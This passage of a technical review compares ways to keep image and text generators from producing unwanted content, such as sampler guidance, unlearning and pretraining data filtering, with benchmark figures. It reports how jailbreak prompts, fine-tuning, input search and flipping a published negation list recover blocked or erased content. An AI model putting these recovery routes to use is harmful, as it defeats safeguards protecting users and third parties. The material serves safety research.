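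*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) treats both methods as versions of one repulsive force. The force moves the current image in the direction that most quickly lowers its average similarity to the listed images, using a similarity score that falls off smoothly with distance. With a fixed fall-off distance, this force matches the Safe Denoiser's push up to a scaling factor. The match with sparse repellency is looser, since the paper proves only that the two forces can have equal strength at one chosen distance.

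Their more practical contribution is about when to apply the force. They use control-barrier functions, a tool from robotics for keeping a machine inside a safe region, to argue that the force must be strong during a critical window early in sampling and should then fade to zero. In a two-dimensional example, the squared distance between the generated points and the target distribution was 1.009 with guidance throughout sampling and 0.937 with guidance that stopped early (lower is better). Sparse repellency shows a similar pattern without a schedule. In one set of runs, only 40% of images still needed a push a fifth of the way through sampling, and 21% two-fifths of the way through.

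### What the lists covered, and what got through

For nudity, Kim and colleagues filled the Safe Denoiser's negation set with 515 images from I2P, a benchmark of prompts for inappropriate images, choosing those that the detector NudeNet scored above 0.6. They tested the method alongside SLD and alongside SAFREE, which finds unsafe words in a prompt and alters their numerical representation. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) gives results for Safety-Guided Flow on the same tests. The percentages below are the share of generated images that NudeNet scored above 0.6, and the FID scores are for ordinary prompts.

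| Protection on Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Ring-A-Bell (79 adversarial prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 adversarial prompts) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 88.1% | 36.5 |
| SLD and Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.6 |
| SLD and Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 29.7% | 36.8 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 |
| SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 42.3% | 23.7 |

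Adding example images helped most where the prompt's wording revealed least about the unwanted content, as with SLD on MMA-Diffusion. It did little harm to image quality and took almost no extra time, with a list of 3,000 images adding 0.07 seconds to a 4.22-second run. But the protection is still weak against a determined user. At a failure rate of 46.9%, someone trying MMA-Diffusion prompts at random would get a nude image after about two attempts. The results may also overstate how well the Safe Denoiser works, because the same detector was used to choose its example images and grade its output.

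A broader list gave smaller gains. For seven kinds of inappropriate content, including hate, self-harm and violence, Kim and colleagues used 3,000 I2P images as examples and tested on prompts from another dataset, CoPro. Without any text-based protection, the average probability that a classifier gave to an image being inappropriate fell from 0.223 to 0.187. With SAFREE, it fell from 0.153 to 0.144. A long list of mixed examples does not protect equally against everything on it, and some categories got worse. With SAFREE, the score for illegal activity rose from 0.144 to 0.161.

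The size and visual distinctness of the forget domain also matter. When the Safe Denoiser steered an ImageNet model away from Chihuahuas, the share of requested Chihuahua images that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero, but precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, fell from 0.72 to 0.62. When it steered a face generator away from women, the share of generated faces that were women's fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%. At the start of sampling, the noise contains no information about the picture, so w is the unwanted share of the data. For the faces, the odds are therefore about 1.8 from the first step, compared with 0.01 for a forget domain of 1% of the data. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, recommend retraining instead when the unwanted data are comparable in size to the rest.

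Some newer image generators take only a few steps, so small corrections have little chance to add up, and large ones spoil the image. In Choi and Yoon (2026), *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, Safety-Guided Flow raised the share of Ring-A-Bell prompts that succeeded in producing nudity from 64.6% to 72.2% on an eight-step model. On a four-step model, it lowered the share from 70.9% to 65.8%. Choi and Yoon had tuned the timing and strength of the guidance.

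Their own method replaces the list with a classifier that judges the estimated clean image. It reached 26.6% and 15.2% on the same two models with almost no change in FID. Skipping the first step raised the eight-step figure from 26.6% to 58.2%, which supports the idea of an early critical window. Like a list, the classifier limits what the method can block, since one trained to detect nudity does not stop violence.

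### Sampling from an explicit target

All the practical methods above have a strength setting that somebody must tune. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, object that no setting corresponds to a known output distribution, and that more computation cannot remove the resulting bias. They begin with the distribution they want:

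p_target(x) ∝ p(x) [1 − p(c | x)]^λ

Here p(x) is the pretrained model's distribution, and p(c | x) is the probability that image x belongs to the unwanted category c. If p(c | x) is 20%, setting λ to 1 multiplies p(x) by 0.8, and setting λ to 16 multiplies it by 0.8^16, or about 0.03. The results are then rescaled to add up to one.

The method generates many images together and, as it does so, trains a small classifier to estimate p(c | x). It has examples of unwanted images but none known to be acceptable, only the model's unsorted output. Positive-unlabeled learning therefore estimates the acceptable images' contribution to the classifier's loss by subtraction. If a fifth of ordinary output is unwanted, we can take the average loss over all output, treating every image as acceptable, and subtract a fifth of the average loss over the unwanted examples, treated the same way. The sampler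 then gives each unfinished image a weight based on the target, and from time to time copies images with high weights and drops those with low ones. An existing method, such as the Safe Denoiser or SLD, can propose each step, and the weights correct its bias.

Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the output distribution converges to the target as the number of examples and the number of images generated simultaneously grow without limit. The proof assumes that the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and that p(c | x) stays a fixed margin away from both 0 and 1. Under the second assumption, the target gives some probability to every image the model could produce, however unwanted, so a sampler that matches the target exactly can still produce unwanted content.

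In a test with twelve clusters of points, three of them unwanted, points from ordinary sampling had an average 25.3% probability of belonging to an unwanted cluster. The new method cut this to 1.2%, the same as a sampler given the correct answer, and came close to the right distribution over the other nine clusters. A strong negative prompt reached 1.8% but concentrated the samples in a few of those nine.

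Takagi and Sugiyama then steered Stable Diffusion v1.4 away from Van Gogh's style on a prompt for a café terrace at night. Instead of using a list of paintings, they added "in the style of Van Gogh" to the prompt and steered away from the result. When they generated 128 images at a time, a style detector's average score fell to 0.235. The quarter of unguided images that looked least like Van Gogh scored 0.238. Halving the number of simultaneous images raised the score to 0.276 and worsened FID from 28.10 to 33.46. More computation therefore improves the result, but a user who wants one picture has to generate a whole batch.

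On CIFAR-10, with 200 example images for each unwanted class, the method gave better image quality than the Safe Denoiser when both avoided the unwanted classes equally well. Takagi and Sugiyama used a simpler classifier loss there because they had few examples, so their proof does not directly cover that experiment.

### The same correction for text

Text diffusion models, unlike ordinary language models, begin with a row of masks and fill in tokens over many steps. Their denoiser gives a probability for every possible token at each position. Yusuf, Jiang and Park's Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) applies the Safe Denoiser's identity to these probabilities, with unsafe texts as the negation set.

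Comparison with listed examples is much stricter for text than for images. Adding noise to a picture changes every pixel a little, but masking a text leaves the remaining words intact. A draft that differs from a listed text in a single visible word could not have come from it, so the exact formula gives the listed text a weight of zero. After a few steps, no listed text matches. SAD therefore tolerates mismatches and adjusts for length, which keeps the correction working but takes it further from the exact formula. Yusuf and colleagues say SAD is "not a safety certificate".

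The reduction in unsafe text is modest. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of toxic text, a small model called MDLM gave unsafe continuations 38.4% of the time. A negation set of 1,000 texts from the same collection reduced this to 32.6%, and sets from two other collections reduced it to 32.8% and 33.4%. The model's answers to harmless prompts remained about as similar to reference answers as before.

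*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) later found that SAD can make harmless text less fluent. With the larger model LLaDA, SAD lowered the unsafe rate from 38.6% to 32.4% but raised perplexity on harmless prompts from 17.5 to 30.0. Perplexity here measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. The paper's own method, SADDER, corrects only the positions where the model's internal activations look more like those for harmful answers than for safe ones. It lowered the unsafe rate to 29.4%, with a perplexity of 18.4. Generating eight answers and keeping the one that scored best lowered the unsafe rate further, to 19.0%, with a perplexity of 19.5, but took eight times the computation.

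How well SAD works against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) depends on the attack. Yusuf, Jiang and Park gave SAD 1,000 examples from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On a version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions, the success rate of an attack called PAD fell from 45.6% to 29.6%, but that of another attack, DIJA, fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%. In the later paper's tests on a model called Dream, SAD raised DIJA's success rate from 82.0% to 85.3%.

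### Who controls the sampler

Negative guidance suits a company that runs its own model, because the company can respond to a complaint by adding examples to a list, without any training. Stable Diffusion imitated Munch's *The Scream* when given a prompt about Barbie in famous paintings, even though the prompt did not mention Munch. The Safe Denoiser suppressed the style using four versions of the painting as its negation set. The company can also remove an entry that blocks too much, and combine the list with text filters and checks on finished images. The exact formula also gives researchers a clear standard for measuring their approximations.

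However, the list covers only what someone thought to put on it. The weights also still hold the unwanted content, so anyone with an open-weight model can recover it with no extra work by running an ordinary sampler.

Publishing a negation set with the model can make unwanted content easier to obtain. A user can change the sign of the correction so that it steers the sampler towards the listed examples instead of away from them. The set may also be sensitive, because a list meant to keep out private photographs or dangerous laboratory methods has to contain some of them.

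## How does unlearning after training compare?

Unlearning changes a finished model's weights, so it works even with an ordinary sampler. Like steering the sampler, it doesn't require a new training run. The main uncertainty is how much of the forget domain an edit removes and how much it only makes harder to reach.

### Data redaction

Kong and Chaudhuri proposed a way for GANs to reach the restricted distribution described earlier. The developer resumes the GAN's training after moving the unwanted images from the real examples to the fakes:

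p_fake = λ p_G + (1 − λ) p_U

Here p_G is the distribution of the generator's own output, p_U is a distribution over the unwanted images, and λ sets their proportions. The discriminator, the network that classifies images as real or fake, learns to reject gore along with poor imitations, so gore no longer passes as real. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the optimal generator produces exactly the restricted distribution. The method penalises outputs instead of deleting examples, so it also works on faults that were never in the training data, such as blurring.

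Models that take prompts need a different method, because every possible prompt has its own distribution. For these, Kong and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, redirect the unwanted prompts. Let H be the conditioning network, which turns a prompt c into the numbers that steer the image network, and let H' be its edited version. The aim is

H'(c) = H(ĉ) if c is unwanted, and H'(c) = H(c) otherwise

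where ĉ is a reference prompt with the unwanted words replaced. Training adjusts only H'. It minimises the average distance between H'(c) and H(c) over ordinary prompts, plus a multiple of the average distance between H'(c) and H(ĉ) over unwanted ones. Some simple models take a label instead of a prompt, and H holds one column of numbers per label. The developer can then copy the column for "8" over the column for "3", and a request for a 3 will produce an 8.

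Redacting phrases such as "white belly" from a generator of bird pictures took about half an hour on one graphics card, compared with more than a day for the original training. But redaction doesn't change the layers that draw the picture, and it acts only on prompts that the developer has listed or can recognise with a classifier. Kong and Chaudhuri acknowledge that an innocent prompt such as "a day in the park" might occasionally produce a violent image. Redirecting prompts about violence would not prevent this.

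### Selective Amnesia

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, borrow from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Their method trains the model to produce something harmless, the surrogate, when it gets the forget prompt. Training maximises

E[log p(surrogate image | forget prompt)] − λ Σ_i (F_i / 2)(θ_i − θ_i*)² + E[log p(retained image | retained prompt)]

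The sum in the middle penalises moving each weight θ_i away from its original value θ_i*. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's output is to that weight. With λ at 50, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 if F_i is 2 but only 0.005 if F_i is 0.02, so training mostly changes weights that matter little to what the model already does. The last term continues training the model on images from the retain domain. The original model generates these images, so the developer does not need the training data.

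Directly lowering the probability of the unwanted images may not work, because diffusion models are trained on a lower bound of that probability, and the bound can fall without the probability falling. When Heng and Soh tried this on a small model of handwritten digits, it still drew the unwanted zeros and its other digits got worse. Raising the probability of surrogate images instead avoids this problem. Heng and Soh prove that, for a model that fits its data perfectly, this must lower the average log-probability of the old images. The drop equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old images and the surrogate, so a less similar surrogate causes more forgetting.

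With random pixels as the surrogate for aeroplanes on CIFAR-10, a classifier's average probability for "aeroplane" fell from 97.9% to 15.6%, compared with 10% for a pure guess among ten classes. Rehearsal was essential, because without it the FID of the other nine classes rose from 9.08 to 126.

For Stable Diffusion, Heng and Soh used more useful surrogates, such as pictures of "a middle aged man" for the prompt "Brad Pitt". After they replaced Angelina Jolie, prompts about the film *Maleficent* that did not name her also produced a different woman. This helps if the aim is to protect a person's likeness, but Heng and Soh also saw slight changes to other celebrities with similar features.

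### Concept erasure in the denoiser

Many concept-erasure methods retrain the denoiser to treat a concept's prompt like a neutral one. A widely used example is Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD). Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write its training target as

e_target = e*(x_t) − η [e*(x_t, c) − e*(x_t)]

Here e* is the noise estimate of a frozen copy of the original model, with or without the prompt c. Training adjusts the working copy until its estimate for c matches the target. If η is 0, the target is the estimate for an empty prompt, so "Van Gogh" comes to have the same effect as no prompt. A positive η moves the target further from the frozen model's estimate for c, which builds the sampler's negative guidance into the weights. If the frozen model estimates 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then η = 1 gives a target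 of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

ESD has two main versions. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, while ESD-u edits the rest of the denoiser. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) also changes cross-attention, but computes the new weights with a formula instead of training.

The choice of neutral target affects how well the model preserves the concepts it should keep. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* argues that mapping every erased concept to the same generic target ignores how erasing one concept affects others. Its method chooses a separate target for each erased concept, and this preserved unrelated concepts better in the paper's tests.

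### RMU for language models

A hazardous subject in a language model rarely has one name that a developer could redirect. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), introduced in 2024, therefore works on activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model reads. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training, and minimises

‖h(forget text) − k u‖² + α ‖h(retain text) − h_0(retain text)‖²

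Here h is the layer's activations in the edited model and h_0 is those in the original. The constant k sets how far training pushes the activations for the forget domain, and α sets the weight of the retain domain. After training, text about the forget domain produces activations near k u regardless of its content, so they carry little information that later layers can use. Activations for other text stay close to the original. Training updates only a few layers, ending at the chosen one, so the later layers keep whatever they had learned.

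### Five approaches on the same prompts

Heng and Soh compared several approaches to removing nudity on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, with one image per prompt. The comparison dates from 2023, but it includes a model whose developers filtered nudity from its training data (Stable Diffusion 2.1), a sampler method (SLD) and two kinds of unlearning. The numbers are counts of body parts that NudeNet classified as exposed, so one image can count more than once.

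| Approach | Female breasts | Genitalia | Buttocks | Armpits, belly, feet, male breasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unprotected | 295 | 29 | 40 | 445 | 809 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, filtered data | 154 | 20 | 24 | 357 | 555 |
| SLD on 1.4 | 42 | 1 | 7 | 154 | 204 |
| ESD-u on 1.4 | 26 | 4 | 13 | 90 | 133 |
| Selective Amnesia on 1.4 | 83 | 16 | 19 | 174 | 292 |

The filtered model, version 2.1, had 31% fewer detections than version 1.4, while ESD-u had 84% fewer. This doesn't show that filtering is weaker than unlearning in general, because version 2.1 also has a different text encoder from version 1.4 and comes from a separate training run. The table also doesn't measure how easily the nudity would return.

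The detector made mistakes too. Of the 16 Selective Amnesia images it flagged as showing female genitalia, only 10 did. It also often labelled men's chests as women's. More than half of the detections for the unprotected model were of armpits, bellies, feet or male breasts, which many people would not call nudity.

The ranking also depends on the prompt. Selective Amnesia did worse than SLD on I2P, mostly on prompts that named artists or figures associated with nudity but didn't ask for it. But it did better than SLD on the prompt "a photo of a naked person", with 245 detections of female breasts on 1,000 images, compared with 351 for SLD. ESD-u had 55, and the unprotected model had 1,389.

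Unlearning can also lower the count of unwanted images by damaging the model's ability to generate content it should keep. When Heng and Soh erased Brad Pitt with ESD-x, 34.7% of the images had no detectable face, up from 10.4% in the original model. With Selective Amnesia, only 5.8% had no detectable face, though the faces resembled Pitt slightly more often.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage for Van Gogh's style. ESD removed the style from 90% of images, but when prompts requested the style of one of five other artists, the share of images lacking that style rose from 6.2% to 37.0%. ESD did not affect everyday objects. Another method, SAeUron, removed Van Gogh's style from every image but also removed all five unrelated objects tested.

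### What remains in the weights

An edited model that no longer draws a dog on request may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may still have that ability but the word "dog" no longer triggers it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. They used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles, then tested each edited model in several ways.

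One test was a search for a new text input that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 sampling steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. Its last column instead gives the share of correct images for unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Best input found | Finishing the original's picture | Unrelated concepts |
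|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

On ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to remove the concept. In the other tests, the methods that left the least of it also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which repeats an edit similar to UCE's several times, change only cross-attention. This leaves most of the image-making network unchanged, which helps explain why these methods have light side effects but leave much of the concept behind. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget domain, leaves the least of the concept and has the heaviest side effects.

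No single test can establish that a concept is gone. Task Vector resisted the search for a new input, but when Lu and colleagues gave the model part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled in the rest recognisably. Adding extra noise during sampling sometimes brought back a concept that the input search had failed to recover. These tests give the model different amounts of help. A picture started by the original model already contains some of the concept, so finishing it is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than drawing it from pure noise. People trying to recover erased concepts have found many other ways to do it.

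Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited erasure more directly in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* by looking inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally standing for something recognisable. They gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and found features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. They then added about 30 of those features back while the edited model generated new scenes. They kept the features in the same proportions as in the original model, but chose the overall strength that had best restored the concept in a separate set of scenes.

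The audit covered 67 suitable combinations of six erasure methods and 13 concepts, and the erased concept returned in 40 of them. A concept counted as returned if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than when the researchers added random features. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, compared with 14 of 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos. ESD-u again left less to find than ESD-x, with 5 of 13 concepts returning instead of 8.

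The total of 40 is probably too high because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing where to add the features and counted a combination if either rule worked. Alone, the rules succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. In a new test of cats erased with UCE, with the settings fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. That difference of about 15 percentage points is below the study's own 20-point threshold. Some detections were of cat fur without a cat, but human raters judged that 10 of 20 images in one sample showed a cat in the requested scene.

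Even a clear success would be hard to interpret, because the added features come from the original model. They could make the edited model draw a cat when the prompt did not mention one, so they may be supplying the missing knowledge instead of reactivating knowledge that was still there. The audit does show that the edited model can still draw a cat once its activations represent "cat", which fits a broken link. A failed audit does little to show that the knowledge is gone, because a cruder intervention, which added the average difference between the two sets of activations, brought back Van Gogh and Monet where the selected features had not.

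### What further training brings back

For open-weight models, the effort needed to recover erased content matters more than what an audit finds. Li and colleagues took six Stable Diffusion 1.4 models from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style, and trained each on pictures in that style. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Training ran for 100 steps with one picture per step.

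After being retrained on those 100 pictures, a model that had unlearned the style with AdvUnlearn still produced 72.5% of its images without it, down from 92%. For ESD, UCE and two other methods, the figure was between 1.5% and 18.5%. For CeFlune, which Li and colleagues introduce in the same paper, it fell from 99% to 0%. CeFlune retrains only the few layers that respond most distinctively to a concept. On average, it was the most resistant of nine methods to attempts to recover concepts without retraining the model, so that kind of resistance is poor evidence that unlearning will survive retraining.

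AdvUnlearn may have achieved its result partly because it changes the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, while the new training added weights only to the image network. An attacker who also trained the text encoder might recover the style faster.

Erased concepts can return even when nobody is trying to restore them. Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned edited models in ten stages on pictures of other subjects, starting with the subjects closest to the erased concept. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and a separate score for similarity to the prompt passed a threshold.

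Golf balls erased with ESD-u returned at the first stage, after 50 pictures, and those erased with ESD-x returned at the fourth. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage with ESD-u and not at all with ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that style takes more training to rebuild than an object because it is spread across many layers. They also point out that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u edits, so it can reverse those edits directly. Both explanations are plausible but rest on results for two concepts. ESD-x lasted longer here even though Lu and colleagues found that it leaves more of a concept behind. Breaking the link to a concept can therefore last longer than a deeper edit when the new data is unrelated to that concept.

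Their defence, projected gradient unlearning, adds 100 steps of training after the erasure. It first records which directions in each layer's activations are active for concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls, marbles and ping-pong balls for a golf ball. It then removes the part of each update that lies along those directions. This took about six minutes. With the defence, golf balls erased with ESD-u returned at the fourth stage instead of the first, while those erased with ESD-x returned at the fourth stage with or without it. Using other sports balls as the reference concepts delayed the return only to the second stage, so visual similarity mattered more than category.

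Van Gogh's style no longer counted as revived, because the classifier recognised it in at most 28.6% of images, just under the 30% threshold. With a slower method, Meta-Unlearning, recognition peaked at 35.2%, which counted as a failure, although the method kept golf balls out completely. Aladawi and colleagues' projection constrains only the developer's own 100 steps, and a user who fine-tunes the released model can move the weights in any direction. The case for the defence therefore rests on these measurements and not on the guarantee they claim, that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure.

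### Making later learning harder

Gradient sealing tries to stop a language model from learning the forget domain after release, whether or not the model knew it before. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a model whose current weights produce no forbidden answers can still learn them quickly, because its speed of learning depends on the gradients that new data produces.

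The method uses gates, which are units inside each layer that control how much of a signal passes through. Each gate computes a number u from its input and applies a curve called SiLU to it. The gradient that reaches the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of that curve, which is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.03 at u = −5, so a gate with a very negative u learns slowly.

The developer first trains a copy of the model on sample text from the forget domain and notes which gates' values rise. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original model to suppress forbidden answers, keep its ordinary abilities and push those gates below a negative threshold τ. The sealing part of the loss averages max(0, u − τ)² over the chosen gates, where u is a gate's value, so it has no effect on gates already below the threshold.

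Li and colleagues tested this on facts about 20 authors that the models had never seen. The developer and the later user used different questions about the same authors. The researchers scored the models by extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete an answer given less of it. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the highest score among checkpoints that kept at least 90% of its ordinary ability was 50.1% without a defence and 27.9% with sealing.

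Larger models got much less protection. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the score after five passes through the new data was 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without it. When the developer had used the same questions as the later user, sealing cut the score to 45.1%, but other checkpoints still reached 96.1%. A developer will rarely know what data a later user will train on, so the test with different questions is more realistic.

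The protection may be weak partly because models can learn through many channels. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues blocked all learning through the 10% of channels in each layer that they had ranked as most important, which reduced what the model learned by only 24%. Sealing lowered the average slope at the chosen gates by only about a quarter. The defended models could still learn harmless material about as well as undefended ones.

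The same paper tests models that already had hazardous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions about biology. Without a defence, the model answered 65.4% correctly. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on biology texts that the developer had not used, the sealed model scored 34.1% and an RMU model 34.8%, while seven other methods scored between 35.7% and 40.0%. RMU seems to hold up better here than the unlearning that Casper and colleagues describe, which failed within dozens of steps. But scores hardly changed during the fine-tuning for any method, which suggests that the training was too weak to reveal differences between them. No model got near 65.4%, so the test shows only that recovering the knowledge takes more than 125 such steps.

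### Speed and late requests

The best case for unlearning is that a developer can quickly apply it to an existing model without the original training data. In the timings Li and colleagues give alongside CeFlune, UCE took 1.4 seconds to remove parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The slowest method they timed, AdvUnlearn, took 53 hours, but it was also the best at keeping Van Gogh's style out after fine-tuning. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor. *Z-Erase* (2026) needs about 35 minutes per concept on a newer image-generator design that processes text and image together.

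This speed matters because many requests arrive after training. An artist may object to imitations of their style, or a person may invoke a legal right to have their data deleted. A developer who relied on filtering would have to retrain the model for each request or wait for the next version. Unlearning also suits a company that keeps its weights private, since users cannot undo the edit by fine-tuning unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

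However, repeated edits can interfere with one another. CeFlune removed five concepts from an average of 96.2% of images when it erased each from a separate model, but only 83.9% when it erased all five from the same model. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tests 100 erasures in sequence, as if requests were arriving over time. With the paper's own method, CEASE, the model almost never produced the erased celebrities, and most of the others stayed recognisable. Existing methods that erased more thoroughly also damaged the concepts they were supposed to keep.

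Unlearning can also expose what a developer wanted removed from an open-weight model. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that comparing the edited weights with the original ones can reveal which concepts were erased, including names removed to protect people's privacy.

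## How well does removing the data work in language models?

Unlike an unlearned model, a model trained on filtered text has no earlier version whose weights could reveal what its developer removed. But the developer has to decide what to omit before training begins, and then find it among hundreds of millions of documents.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology related to weapons. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. It is a multiple-choice test, written by experts, on virology and laboratory methods that are relevant to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The test's makers also collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used the first set as examples of the forget domain.

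The filter first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the forget-domain papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics". Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.

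A classifier called ModernBERT-Large can then read the remaining 8%. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all their hazardous examples were scientific papers, but the web contains the same information in many other forms, so they had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers set the threshold this low because they would rather lose harmless documents than miss hazardous ones.

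The filter takes little computation because most documents need only a search for listed words. Building it and running it on all the training data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About 70% of that went into preparing examples and training the classifier, which a developer does only once, so the filter's computation should be a smaller percentage of training for a larger model.

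O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens made up a final phase with more science and more question-and-answer text. Their "strong" filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. Their "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it deleted only 5.0%.

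### What the filtered models knew

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. Three language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right when shown only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also ran a "cloze" version of the test, in which the model never sees the answer choices together. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

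| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (predicting what happens next) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

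The filtered models score about the same as random guessing on the cloze version, but on multiple choice they keep roughly half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from clues in the wording of the options, which the models can't compare in the cloze version.

The filter might also have lowered scores by removing practice questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

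General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably mostly noise, because O'Brien and colleagues also report a score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model in a separate comparison. A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model was weak and had only 18 points of hazardous knowledge to lose. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a much more capable model would work out from the biology left in its training data.

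### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the forget-domain papers, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies they compared had used a longer attack of this kind.

For comparison, they gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking. Like RMU, it scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-domain text. Circuit breaking does this by training them to be at right angles to the original activations. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, with no attempt to teach hazardous biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

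Even a tenfold increase in the cost of reversing a safeguard can leave that cost low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. This is plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues report that their attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost $85 at $2.50 an hour.

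O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle, noting that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that money also paid experts to write questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so in this case an attacker would mainly have to know which ones to download. Unpublished knowledge would be much harder to obtain, but it is also less likely to be in the training data. Filtering therefore adds the most protection for knowledge that is scattered across the web and takes expertise to collect.

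Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that adding suppression to filtering makes the removed knowledge harder to recover. O'Brien and colleagues instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-domain papers with wrong information and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real material on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised their scores on the other tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

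### When the prompt supplies the facts

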